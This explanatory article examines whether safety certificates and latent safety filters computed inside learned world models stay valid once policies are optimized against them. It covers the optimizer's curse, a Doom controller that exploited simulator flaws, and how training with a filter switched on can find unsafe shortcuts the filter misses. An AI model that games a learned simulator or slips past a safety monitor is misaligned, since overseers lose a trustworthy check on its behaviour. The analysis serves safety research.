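# Do safety certificates computed inside learned simulators survive optimization pressure?

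## What is a safety certificate computed inside a learned simulator?

A world model is a learned simulator. Engineers train it on records of what a robot or other agent observed and did, until it can predict the next observation from the current one and an action. A safety certificate is a computed statement that some behaviour avoids failure, along with the assumptions it depends on. For example, a certificate might show that a robot arm under a given controller spills a drink in at most one run out of a hundred, provided that the cups and tables resemble those in the tests. Developers can now compute certificates inside a world model without moving the robot, but the result then describes the model rather than the world in which the robot has to act.

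Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. A state s describes the situation at one moment, an action a is what the agent does in that state, and the environment's transition rule gives the next state or the probabilities of several next states. A policy π is a rule that chooses an action in each state. Each step earns a reward r, a number that measures how well the step served the task. The return of a run is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its weight. The value of a policy is its expected return. In the standard setup, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes, designers prefer the policy with the higher value.

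A rollout is the sequence of observations and actions that results from running a policy. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a guide to testing robot policies in world models, distinguishes real rollouts, where cameras and sensors supply each new observation, from world-model rollouts, where the model predicts it. In a world-model rollout, the policy reacts to each prediction and the next prediction builds on the last, so small errors can accumulate.

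Developers accept that risk because real failures are expensive and sometimes injure people. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) used simulation to test whether their robot policies respect common-sense precautions, because staging enough dangerous scenes on hardware would have endangered the robot and people nearby. They used an image editor to add hazards to pictures of a tabletop, then ran a policy in a video model they had fine-tuned on robot data. The simulated gripper touched a person's hand when instructed to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop with scissors still inside when instructed to close it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props and saw the same behaviour on the real robot.

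Other hazards have no usable equations. An engineer can express a collision as a distance that falls to zero, but nobody has a comparable formula for candy sliding out of a soft bag. Physics simulators are hard to tune for liquids and deformable objects. A world model can learn such events, but it needs recordings of them.

### Three kinds of certificate

Some certificates bound how well a policy does on average, or how often it fails. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) computes one from many simulated trials and a few real ones. Suppose that a policy fails in 5% of 1,000 simulated scenes. The developer repeats 50 of those scenes, chosen at random, in reality and finds a failure rate 4 percentage points above the simulated rate for the same 50. The corrected estimate is 5 + 4 = 9%, and a confidence interval around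 it allows for the limited number of trials. The interval contains the true rate with a chosen probability, say 95%, even if the simulator is poor, though a poor simulator makes the interval wider. In tests with a physics-based simulator, the method saved 20 to 25% of the hardware trials. It assumes that the test scenes are independent draws from the conditions in which the robot will work, and that the policy is fixed before the evaluation. If a developer runs the procedure on a hundred policies and keeps the one with the best result, the interval for that policy no longer has a 95% chance of containing its true failure rate.

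A safety value function certifies states instead of averages. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental difficulty in safety-critical control is that an action can violate no constraint and still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a car one metre from a wall at full speed has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. The safety value is calculated from a margin ℓ(s), which is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere. Each policy's run from a state s has a lowest margin, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) defines the safety value V(s) as the highest such minimum that any policy can achieve. If V(s) is negative, as it is for the car, even the best policy leads to failure. Control theorists call this analysis Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

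A safety filter puts the value function to use. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes such a filter as a monitor that evaluates each proposed command, paired with a mechanism that replaces the unsafe ones. In the simplest design, the replacement comes from a fallback policy that always picks the action with the highest safety value. The certificate is the statement that this fallback policy avoids failure from every state with a positive value. The filter can therefore let any policy it supervises act freely until that policy is about to leave the safe region. *Human-AI Safety* applies the scheme to chatbots, with the example of a filter that amends an answer to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

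Coverage statements, the remaining kind, treat the monitor as a black box and measure how often it misses. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) explains the method, conformal calibration, for a filter that gives every proposed action a danger score. The developer sets aside 99 actions known to be unsafe, sorts their scores, and makes the fifth-lowest score the threshold. The filter accepts only actions that score below it. A new unsafe action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it scores below the threshold with a probability of at most 5%. If the fallback policy can also keep a recoverable system recoverable, the filtered robot leaves the recoverable region with a probability of at most 5% on each step.

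The bound holds even if the classifier behind the score is bad, though a bad classifier typically refuses more safe actions. The bound depends entirely on exchangeability, the assumption that swapping the calibration hazards and the new hazard would not change their joint distribution. This assumption fails when a planner proposes hazards of a kind missing from the calibration set.

### How the latent safety filter works

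In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) put a safety value function inside a world model and call the result LatentSafe.

An encoder turns each camera image, along with the robot's own position readings, into a latent z, a list of numbers that represents the state. In Mootz and colleagues' driving task, z has 544 entries, while the image has about 49,000. They point out that if this compression gives a safe situation and an unsafe one the same latent, no filter that uses only the latent can tell them apart, so a certificate for the latent does not automatically cover the true system.

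A transition model then learns to predict the next latent z′ from z and the action. Training compares each prediction with the latent of the image that actually followed and doesn't require the true positions of objects.

People define failure by labelling recordings. For the candy experiments described below, the lead author spent about two and a half hours labelling 1,300 recordings, marking in each the frame after which every image showed a failure. A small network ℓ(z) learns from these labels to output positive numbers for safe latents and negative numbers for failures. Its loss averages max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) over the safe images and max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) over the failures, so it is zero when ℓ(z) is at least δ for every safe image and at most −δ for every failure. The classifier recognises spills that have already happened but does not predict future ones.

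The warning comes from the safety value, which Nakamura and colleagues define by a Bellman equation, an equation that ties the value of a state to the values of its successors:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

The equation is easiest to read from the inside out. The maximum picks the action with the best predicted future. The minimum then takes the worse of that future and the present margin, because a good future does not undo a spill. The discount mixes in a little of the present margin, so that the equation has exactly one solution and repeated updates converge to it. If the transition model gives several possible next latents, V(z′) stands for the average over them.

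Nobody can tabulate V over a 544-dimensional space, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate it with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts. Each rollout starts from the latent of a recorded image, and the transition model generates the rest. In the driving task, they stop the rollouts after 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the training data. The same training produces the fallback policy.

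The filter takes the action that a person or a task policy proposes, predicts the next latent, and evaluates V at that latent. If the value is above a threshold ε, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy acts. In theory ε should be 0, but the experiments used 0.4 in a simulated block task and 0.3 on the real arm to leave a margin for numerical error and delay.

### A bag with three states

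This example applies the equation with γ = 0.9. An arm holds a bag of candy that can be upright, tipping or spilled, with margins of 1, 0.5 and −1. The tipping bag has a positive margin because nothing has fallen out yet. An upright bag stays upright if the arm holds still and starts tipping if the arm jerks it. Once the bag is tipping, the candy spills whether the arm holds still or lowers the bag, and it stays spilled.

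For the spilled bag, V = 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × min{−1, V}, and the solution is V = −1. Both actions lead from tipping to spilled, so the value of tipping is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × min{0.5, −1} = 0.05 − 0.9 = −0.85. For the upright bag the best action is to hold still, which gives V = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1, V}, hence V = 1. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter lets the arm hold still and blocks the jerk, even though the tipping bag would pass the failure classifier. (With γ = 1 the upright equation would shrink to V = min{1, max(V, −1)}, which every number from −1 to 1 satisfies. That is why the discount is there. The experiments set it to 0.9999, at which the value of tipping would be −0.99985.)

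Now give the transition model one mistake. It predicts that lowering the arm brings a tipping bag back upright.

| State | Margin ℓ | V, correct model | V, one wrong transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| upright | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tipping | 0.5 | −0.85 | 0.5 |
| spilled | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The value of tipping is now 0.05 + 0.9 × min{0.5, 1} = 0.5, so the jerk clears the threshold and real candy lands on the table. The calculation is correct for the model. It fails in reality because the maximum over actions selects whichever action has the best predicted outcome, so a single overoptimistic prediction is enough. If the model had instead been too pessimistic about, say, lowering the arm from upright, the maximum would have selected a different action and the table of values would be unchanged.

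### What the filter did in tests

The driving task allows an exact check because its safety values are known. A simulated car moves at a constant 1 metre per second, can steer left or right or go straight, and must avoid a round obstacle of half-metre radius. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 2,000 random drives and compared LatentSafe, which works from images and the car's heading, with a filter that had the true state and dynamics. The two were almost equally good at sorting safe states from unsafe ones, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.984 and 0.987. LatentSafe wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe, or about 1.4% of the truly unsafe ones. From 250 starting states that an exact controller can save, its fallback policy saved 240, compared with 246 for the filter with the true state.

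They also trained a world model on drives without any right turns. The resulting filter classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. The missing data made the filter too cautious, which is a harmless error for a safety certificate. But a world model's errors don't always make the filter more cautious, as the wrong transition in the candy example shows.

In a simulated manipulation task, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it could touch and tilt but not topple. In one recorded 28-step sequence that ended with fallen blocks, the failure classifier detected the failure only at the last step, while the safety value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. Over 50 random starts, LatentSafe reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% under the unfiltered policy to 20%, and raised the share of safe successes from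 64% to 80%. Another filter that estimated the risk of failure in the same world model did worse at both of its settings. Blocks fell in 28% of runs at the looser setting. At the stricter one, they fell in 22%, and the robot failed to finish in another 70%.

The hardware test used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles, and losing a single Skittle counted as a failure. The training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random motion, 150 of clean lifts and 150 of spills. The researchers wanted a reliably bad policy for the filter to supervise, so they trained one on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag from its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. Without the filter, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4, losing one Skittle in each of three runs. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in total, with the filter or without it, so the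 filter did not interfere with it.

The researchers also tested the filter with different bags. It had seen only red Skittles bags on a wooden table, but it still prevented spills with green and purple ones and with a black tablecloth. Candy did spill from both classic and peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer and feel papery. With the classic bag, the filter began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. The researchers suspect that the image encoder recognises a candy bag, while the transition model has learned only how a Skittles bag moves. The number of runs is small, but the pattern fits the structure of the method, since V is only as good as the predicted z′.

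LatentSafe is a certificate only in theory. Nakamura and colleagues write that an exact solution would give an assurance relative to the data behind the world model and the classifier. But they also say that the implementation "currently lacks formal assurances", and in practice the world model, the classifier and the value network can each be wrong. The 20% failure rate in the block task would be hard to reconcile with a formal assurance. Later versions of the filter try to account for the world model's errors. For example, the version in *When World Models Lie* (2026) lowers the safety value when recent predictions have been poor.

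### Valid where, and for which policy?

One policy in the mistaken model of the candy bag always holds the bag still. Another, trained in that model with a reward for every jerk, jerks the bag, lowers it, and jerks again. Neither policy ever spills in the model, so a certificate of zero failures correctly describes how both behave there. In reality, the jerking policy spills on its second step, while the holding policy never spills because it never reaches the state that the model gets wrong.

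People may call a certificate "valid" in three senses. The first is that it is valid in the model, meaning that the bound follows from the model's own predictions, which can be confirmed by checking the calculation. The second is that it is valid in reality for a policy fixed beforehand, without regard to the model's evaluations. The third is that it is valid in reality for a policy chosen by optimizing in the model. Only the third claim covers the agents that developers most want to build with world models, and it is the hardest to support.

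The evidence is good for fixed policies. The Gemini Robotics Team compared their video model with more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked eight policies accurately but underestimated all of their success rates. Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, report a correlation of 0.989 between scores from their world model and scores from real robots. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares a large world model for robot manipulation with a physics simulator instead of real robots. The world model ranked eight policies in exactly the right order, and its predicted success rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points. But such agreement depends on which policies are compared. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a controller that visits new states or exploits an artifact.

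A policy trained or found by search in a world model is optimized against the model's predictions, so the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends tests under heavy optimization. Results so far are mixed. In a *PrimeSim* experiment, 200 steps of reinforcement learning entirely inside the world model raised a policy's success rate in the physics simulator from 61.7% to 73.2%. The world model's own estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%, so it stayed close to the simulator's result, though the developers deliberately kept the run short. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026), one policy's real score fell from 328.8 to 150.0 after 500 further updates against a frozen model, while its score in the model barely changed. On average, however, the model scores in that test also fell.

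LatentSafe already falls partly under the hardest claim, because its fallback policy was optimized in the world model and V predicts how well that policy will do. The candy and block tests therefore tested an optimized policy in the real world, with the mixed results above, but they did not test the filter against an opponent optimized to get past it. The person at the controls and the two candy policies, which had learned by imitation, had not trained against the filter. The block-lifting policy had learned with the help of the same world model, but for its own reward and without the filter in place. If the filter had been part of that training, the training would have reinforced any motion that earned reward and that the filter wrongly passed.

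## How does optimization find the errors in a world model?

Suppose a planner compares several ways of carrying the bag of candy across a table. Every plan has a true safety margin of 0, on the edge of a spill. The world model estimates each margin with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, but the planner executes the plan with the highest estimate, and with more than a handful of plans that estimate is almost certainly too high.

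*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the expected maximum of n such draws as about (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which I used for the middle column below. The right-hand column shows the chance that at least one plan appears to have a margin above 2.

| Plans compared | Apparent margin of the best-looking plan | Chance that some plan appears to exceed 2 |
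|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | over 99.9% |

The apparent margin grows slowly with the number of plans searched, and a million plans would only bring it to about 4.9. Exceeding a fixed safety threshold can take far fewer plans. A threshold of 2 rejects 98% of the plans in this example, but a planner that evaluates a hundred of them has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that passes.

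*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is at most as high. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best option, whose estimation error averages zero.

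The curse inflates the estimate, but the choice can still be good. In a correction to their own figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options whose true values lie one standard deviation of the error apart. Picking the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time, but that estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. A planner can therefore improve its behaviour by searching in a world model while the margin it calculates becomes less trustworthy, which matters for a certificate because it is a claim about that margin.

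Real model errors rarely look like independent draws. Correlation makes the curse milder. If the model misjudges the weight of the candy by the same amount in every plan, choosing among the plans adds no further error. The curse gets worse when the model is more uncertain about some plans than others. Suppose 90 of the 100 plans resemble the training data and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the other 10 lead to situations unlike it and have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking plan will then be one of those 10 more than 99 times in 100.

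The errors also don't have to average zero. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot demonstrations, for example by opening the gripper too early. They executed the altered actions to see which ones failed, then had world models predict the outcomes. On one group of simulated tasks, a model fine-tuned on the standard data rated 80% of 484 failures as likely successes. When compared on a random success and a random failure, it gave the success the higher value about half the time, no better than chance. Fine-tuning on such failures reduced the 80% to between 30% and 43%, and in tests on a real arm the share fell from 90% to 33%. On another group of tasks, however, the same model rated nearly everything as a failure, including the successes.

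Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation of how good such options usually are, which pulls extreme estimates towards that expectation. With the right prior, the chosen option no longer falls short of its estimate on average. Ben-Haim objects by asking "where do you get these pdf's?" (the probability distributions). For a world model, getting the prior right would require knowing how large the errors are in states that nobody has recorded. Pessimistic penalties on uncertain predictions are a rough substitute.

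### What long rollouts add

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training robot policies in generated video, describes two problems with such training. Small errors accumulate over the many actions in a robot's plan, and as training changes the policy, its actions drift away from the data the world model was trained on.

A simple calculation illustrates the first problem. Suppose two models are equally accurate one step ahead, each misplacing the gripper by 1 millimetre on every step. If one also amplifies existing errors by 5% per step, its total error after 100 steps is about 2.6 metres, whereas if the other damps them by 5% per step, its total error never exceeds 2 centimetres.

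Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, experimented with a published world model of a four-legged robot. Models trained only on one-step predictions were more accurate one step ahead than models trained on their own rollouts, but after 100 steps, or 2 seconds, their error was 2.6 times as large. Deleting 30% of a model's weights preserved 90% of its skill one step ahead but only 39% at 2 seconds. Better prediction also didn't guarantee better policies. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the published model, and all of them predicted test data more accurately than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of the 18 copies produced policies that failed, while the original produced policies that walked.

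The audit also shows how drift could make a certificate misleading. The available recording is 200 seconds of trotting in which the robot never falls. In the model, a separate prediction network determines what counts as a fall, and a network trained only on this recording has no examples of falls to learn from. Yet in a physics simulator Singh built, the robot either fell or stood still under policies from every model Singh had trained from scratch. A low count of falls in imagined episodes would therefore be weak evidence that such a policy keeps the robot upright.

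The number of possible plans is also very large. In LatentSafe's driving task, choosing one of three steering actions at each of 25 steps gives about 847 billion sequences. This count overstates the optimization pressure, because most sequences share nearly all their steps and so most of their errors. But training doesn't sample sequences at random, since each update moves the policy towards whatever the model has just scored more highly.

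### Where optimization touches a certificate

Optimization's most familiar way of finding errors is through the task policy. The candy policy, for example, learned to jerk the bag because the model predicted no spill. Running more imagined rollouts of such a policy only narrows the confidence interval around a wrong estimate. A second, separately trained model would help to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* lists other flaws a policy might exploit: visual artifacts, loopholes in the reward, imaginary contacts and mistakes about when an episode ends.

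A safety filter has this problem even when the task policy comes from somewhere else, such as human demonstrations, because computing the safety value is itself an optimization. The value of a state depends on its best available action, and training the fallback policy amounts to searching for that action. Suppose every action in a state leads to failure and has a true value of −1, and the estimate for each action contains an independent error with standard deviation 1. Any one action then has a 16% chance of appearing safe, with an estimated value above 0. With ten actions, the chance that at least one appears safe is 82%, and the highest estimate averages about +0.5.

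The minimum in the Bellman equation limits the effect of model errors, because no state can score above its own present margin and a false escape must also look safe on later steps. But a single wrong transition into a familiar safe state can make it look safe on those steps, as with the tipping bag. The error then spreads backwards, since any state from which the robot can reach the falsely safe one may also look safe. The fallback policy learns to take the false escape, and will do so when the filter switches to it because nothing else looks safe.

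Training also optimizes against the filter if the developer keeps training the task policy with the filter switched on. Each intervention interrupts the task and reduces reward, so training makes interventions rarer. The policy might become safer, or it might settle on unsafe actions that the filter misses, which earn more reward if they are quicker. LatentSafe missed about 1.4% of the unsafe states in the driving task. If a filter misses unsafe shortcuts at that rate, independently of one another, a policy that proposes one at random gets it past the filter 1.4% of the time. Training that tries a hundred different shortcuts has a 76% chance of finding at least one that the filter misses, and the policy can then use it on every run, even though the filter's average miss rate hasn't changed. The policy doesn't need access to the filter's weights for this, only a reward that depends on which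 actions pass.

### The controller that put out fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) is the classic demonstration that controllers exploit flaws in a learned simulator. Engineers had known for decades that this happens in hand-built simulators, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites robotics work on it from 1995.

The experiment used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Two networks learned from 10,000 games played with random actions. One learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and the other learned to predict the probabilities of the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary search then looked for the controller that survived longest in this learned model. The controller had only 1,088 parameters.

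In early experiments, the search found a controller whose movements sometimes kept the imagined monsters from ever firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller's movements made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received the model's hidden state as an input. It could respond to the numbers the model uses to calculate the next frame, while a human player sees only the screen.

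Their remedy was to make the model more random. A setting called temperature controls how widely the model's draws from its predicted probabilities vary. They trained controllers at five temperatures and ran each for 100 games in the real environment:

| Temperature | Mean survival in the model | Mean survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
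| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers with near-perfect scores in the model did slightly worse outside it than random actions, which survive for 210 steps. Optimization doesn't explain all of this gap, because at a temperature of 0.10 the monsters in the model don't shoot, whatever the controller does, and an untrained controller would have scored almost as well there. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of exploitation, because the search had to find the movements that triggered the error.

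At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored lower in the model than in the real game, which is the right direction for a certificate to err in. But Ha and Schmidhuber had to test in the real game to learn that 1.15 was the best setting. A developer who chose the temperature with the highest score in the model would have picked 0.10 and deployed the worst of the five controllers.

### Robots trained in generated video

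World models for robots now generate video, and the policies are often vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In WoVR, the video generator has about 5 billion parameters, and a classifier gives a reward when the generated video appears to show a finished task. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a grasp that succeeds in the generated video but fails when the robot executes it. Reinforcement learning on that video would make the policy more likely to repeat the failed grasp.

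They shorten the chain of predictions by starting many imagined rollouts from recorded moments shortly before the policy tends to fail. They also keep the first real image among the model's inputs, which stops the scene from drifting. They first train the model on 1,500 attempts by the initial policy, then train the policy in that model. The improved policy makes another 1,000 attempts, and they retrain the model once on those before policy training resumes.

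On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that stands in for the real world here, the average success rate rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. Reinforcement learning directly in the benchmark, with the same budget of 2,500 attempts, reached only 44.6%. On real robots, with three tasks per robot and 30 trials per task, success rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise Piper arm.

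The ablations, which remove one component at a time, cover two of the four groups of LIBERO tasks. The initial policy succeeded in 50.0% of trials there, and training in a frozen model raised this to 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the initial policy raised it only to 77.5%. When the extra attempts came from the improved policy instead, the result was 82.5%, or 79.7% without the starts near the point of failure. Most of the gain therefore came from optimizing in a frozen, imperfect model. However, the model's estimate of the policy's success became less accurate before the retraining, as success in the model kept climbing and success in the benchmark lagged further behind. The gap narrowed only after the model had learned from the improved policy's attempts.

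Chen, Liu and colleagues (*HaWMPO*, 2026) keep the world model frozen and discount the reward where the model's video looks unreliable. They generated video for recorded actions, compared it with the camera footage, and trained a network to predict the mismatch as a score H between 0 and 1. The policy receives (1 − αH)R instead of the reward R. With α = 0.3, an imagined success with H = 0.5 earns 0.85 instead of 1. On 50 clips that people had labelled, H identified the hallucinated clip in 94% of pairings with an accurate one, while a standard measure of image quality did so in 31%, worse than guessing.

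On three groups of LIBERO tasks, HaWMPO raised average success from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR without the retraining. On a real G1 robot, it succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, against 27 for the initial policy. After 200 training steps, the discount itself had raised success by 8.0 points on one group of tasks and 2.6 on another, but lowered it by 2.4 on the third. A stronger discount, α = 1, turned that loss into a gain, but finding the right α for a task requires testing outside the model.

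In one run without the discount, success in the benchmark rose from 50.4% after 80 training steps to 54.2% after 120, then fell to 49.6% after 200, which might be a sign of too much optimization. With the discount, it stayed between 52.2% and 52.8%. The drop of under five points may be noise, and on the other two groups success kept rising without the discount.

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), by a different Chen and Liu and their colleagues, tested how well world models predict when a policy leaves their training data. The team gave six models 1,750 action sequences from 50 simulated tasks and ran the same sequences in the simulator for comparison. Some sequences came from expert demonstrations. The rest were slightly altered expert actions, expert actions replayed from a different starting scene, actions from learned policies, and arbitrary feasible movements. All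 six models had trained only on expert demonstrations, and all six did worse on the other sequences. Their average error rose by 2.2 to 4.8 centimetres, on a measure that combines mistakes in the gripper's path with a fixed penalty for broken images. Some of the wrong predictions looked plausible but showed a different motion from the one commanded.

Training on a wider mix of actions reduced the error of all six. The researchers also built a model of their own, WorldSync, with the wider mix and extra training objectives that tie the images to the actions. They then improved the same initial policies with WorldSync and with an expert-trained model, and tested them on real robots, with 25 trials for each figure:

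| Task | Initial policy | After training with the expert-trained model | After training with WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup stacking | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Box packing | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Bread placement | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Pen collection | 72% | 64% | 88% |

The decline in pen collection is two trials out of 25, which could easily be chance. But the two models rank in the same order on all four tasks, and on a fifth in simulation. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from coverage, because the models also differ in design. The training procedure also selects among imagined rollouts. In the simulated task, filters for task progress and consistent actions kept only a few hundred of the 3,000 rollouts in each round. An imagined success that would be a failure in reality can pass the progress filter, and Xu and colleagues found that such predictions are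 common.

Optimizing in a world model improved real robots in all three projects, but under conditions that the Doom search lacked. The policies already imitated human demonstrations when training began, so they started close to the recorded data. Two of the projects also gathered new recordings from the improved policy, and the third stopped after 200 training steps. But the trials measured task success rates, and there were few of them. Even 30 successes in 30 trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence, so none of these experiments could have confirmed a certified failure rate of one in a hundred.

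## How much model error can a guarantee absorb?

Trials of that size can't confirm a failure rate of one in a hundred, but a developer might be able to derive one by certifying the policy in the world model, bounding the model's error, and adding an allowance for that error to the certified failure rate. The size of the allowance depends mostly on whether the error bound holds in every state or only on average.

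### A bound for every policy

Theorists usually measure the error in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If a world model predicts a 0.2% chance of a spill on the next step and the true chance is 0.3%, the error is at least 0.001.

Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within total variation distance δ of the real one, and that we run the same policy in the model and in reality from the same starting state. By a standard result in probability, we can pair the random draws so that the two next states match with probability at least 1 − δ. While the states match, the policy can take the same action in both runs, so the same argument applies at the next step. The two runs therefore match for all T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^T. One run can fail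 while the other succeeds only if their states differ at some step, so the two failure probabilities differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^T, which is at most Tδ.

If a certificate gives a 1% failure probability over 100 steps and δ = 0.001, the true failure probability is at most 1% + 100 × 0.001 = 11%, or 10.5% with the exact expression. Nearly all of that is allowance for model error, and a gap about that large can occur. For example, if a real gripper has a 0.1% chance of slipping on each step and the model leaves out slips, no failures occur in the model, but the real arm drops the bag in 9.5% of runs.

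To keep the error in the failure probability below some ε′ over H steps, the model must be accurate to ε′/H on each step, according to Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) in *RECREG*, a method for replacing a learning agent's unsafe actions. A developer who wants no more than 2% in the example above therefore needs δ = 0.0001. The developer could instead certify more strictly in the model, which *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) recommends for a quadrotor policy trained on simplified dynamics. The allowance for model error is also smaller when runs end early. In *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024), it is δ times the expected number of steps, so a task with a limit of 100 steps that typically ends after 30 needs an allowance of about 3 percentage points instead of 10.

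A δ of 0.001 is demanding for a robot. Suppose a gripper's true position after one step is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and the model predicts the correct spread but a slightly wrong centre. To meet this δ, the predicted centre has to be within about 2.5 micrometres of the true one. A model that predicts a single point, with no spread, is at the maximum distance of 1 from the true distribution, however close the point is to the true centre.

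Total variation also counts errors that don't affect safety. A model that turns every red cup blue is at a total variation distance of 1 from reality and may still predict every spill correctly. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), which studies when an agent can trust its world model, gives a formal example of this kind and concludes that a small total variation is sufficient for safe use but not necessary.

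In reinforcement learning, the corresponding bound is the simulation lemma (Kearns and Singh, 2002), which concerns a policy's value instead of its failure probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them correctly, the policy's values in the model and in reality differ by at most γδ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that this bound is far too loose when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100, yet with δ = 0.05 the lemma allows a gap of 495. The usual proof adds an error of δ at every step, even after the total exceeds a probability of 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two distributions, which keeps at least a fraction 1 − δ of its size at each step, as in the argument with paired runs. Their bound for the same case is 83. They also construct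 a pair of environments that reaches this bound, so improving it would require further assumptions.

These bounds hold for all policies at once, including any policy chosen by optimization. A developer can search a million policies in the model and keep the best one, and the 11% bound still applies. The 1% must be that policy's exact failure probability in the model, though, not an estimate from a few lucky rollouts. Lobel and Parr make a similar point about value. The policy that is optimal in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the gap in their bound. The optimizer's curse adds no further loss because no state has an unusually large model error for the search to exploit.

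### When the error is only an average

Training a world model minimizes its average error over recorded data, and developers check that average on recordings they held back. Neither step gives an error bound for every state, so δ now denotes the model's average error on data like those recordings.

The chance that the two runs separate is at most the sum, over T steps, of the model's average error on the state-action pairs that the policy visits. If the policy visits each pair at most C times as often as it appears in the data, each term is at most Cδ, and the allowance grows from Tδ to TCδ. With C = 20 and the other numbers as before, the allowance is 100 × 20 × 0.001 = 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless once C reaches 10, because it then allows a robot that fails every time.

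A model that is perfect on 99.9% of the data and completely wrong on the remaining 0.1% has an average error of 0.001. A policy that visits the bad part 20 times as often as the data does spends 2% of its steps there, or two steps in a typical 100-step run. If the model fails to predict spills there, most runs could end in a spill.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound of this form for the cost of a policy optimized in a learned model, compared with any other policy. The bound multiplies the average prediction error by the mean of two coverage ratios, one for each policy. They regard the ratio for the comparison policy as unavoidable, since no method can match a policy that spends its time in states where nobody collected data. The main drawback is the ratio for the optimized policy. Nobody knows that policy in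 advance, so the guarantee has to assume the worst one that training could produce, and Ross and Bagnell expect that "this worst case is likely to be realized in practice". Where data is scarce, a model may badly underestimate costs, and the optimizer then favors policies that visit those states.

They address this by alternating between training and data collection. In each round, half of the new data comes from running the current policy in the real system, and the resulting bound no longer contains the optimized policy's ratio. WoVR similarly retrains on the improved policy's attempts. This is a drawback for a safety certificate, because someone has to run policies on real hardware before those policies have been certified.

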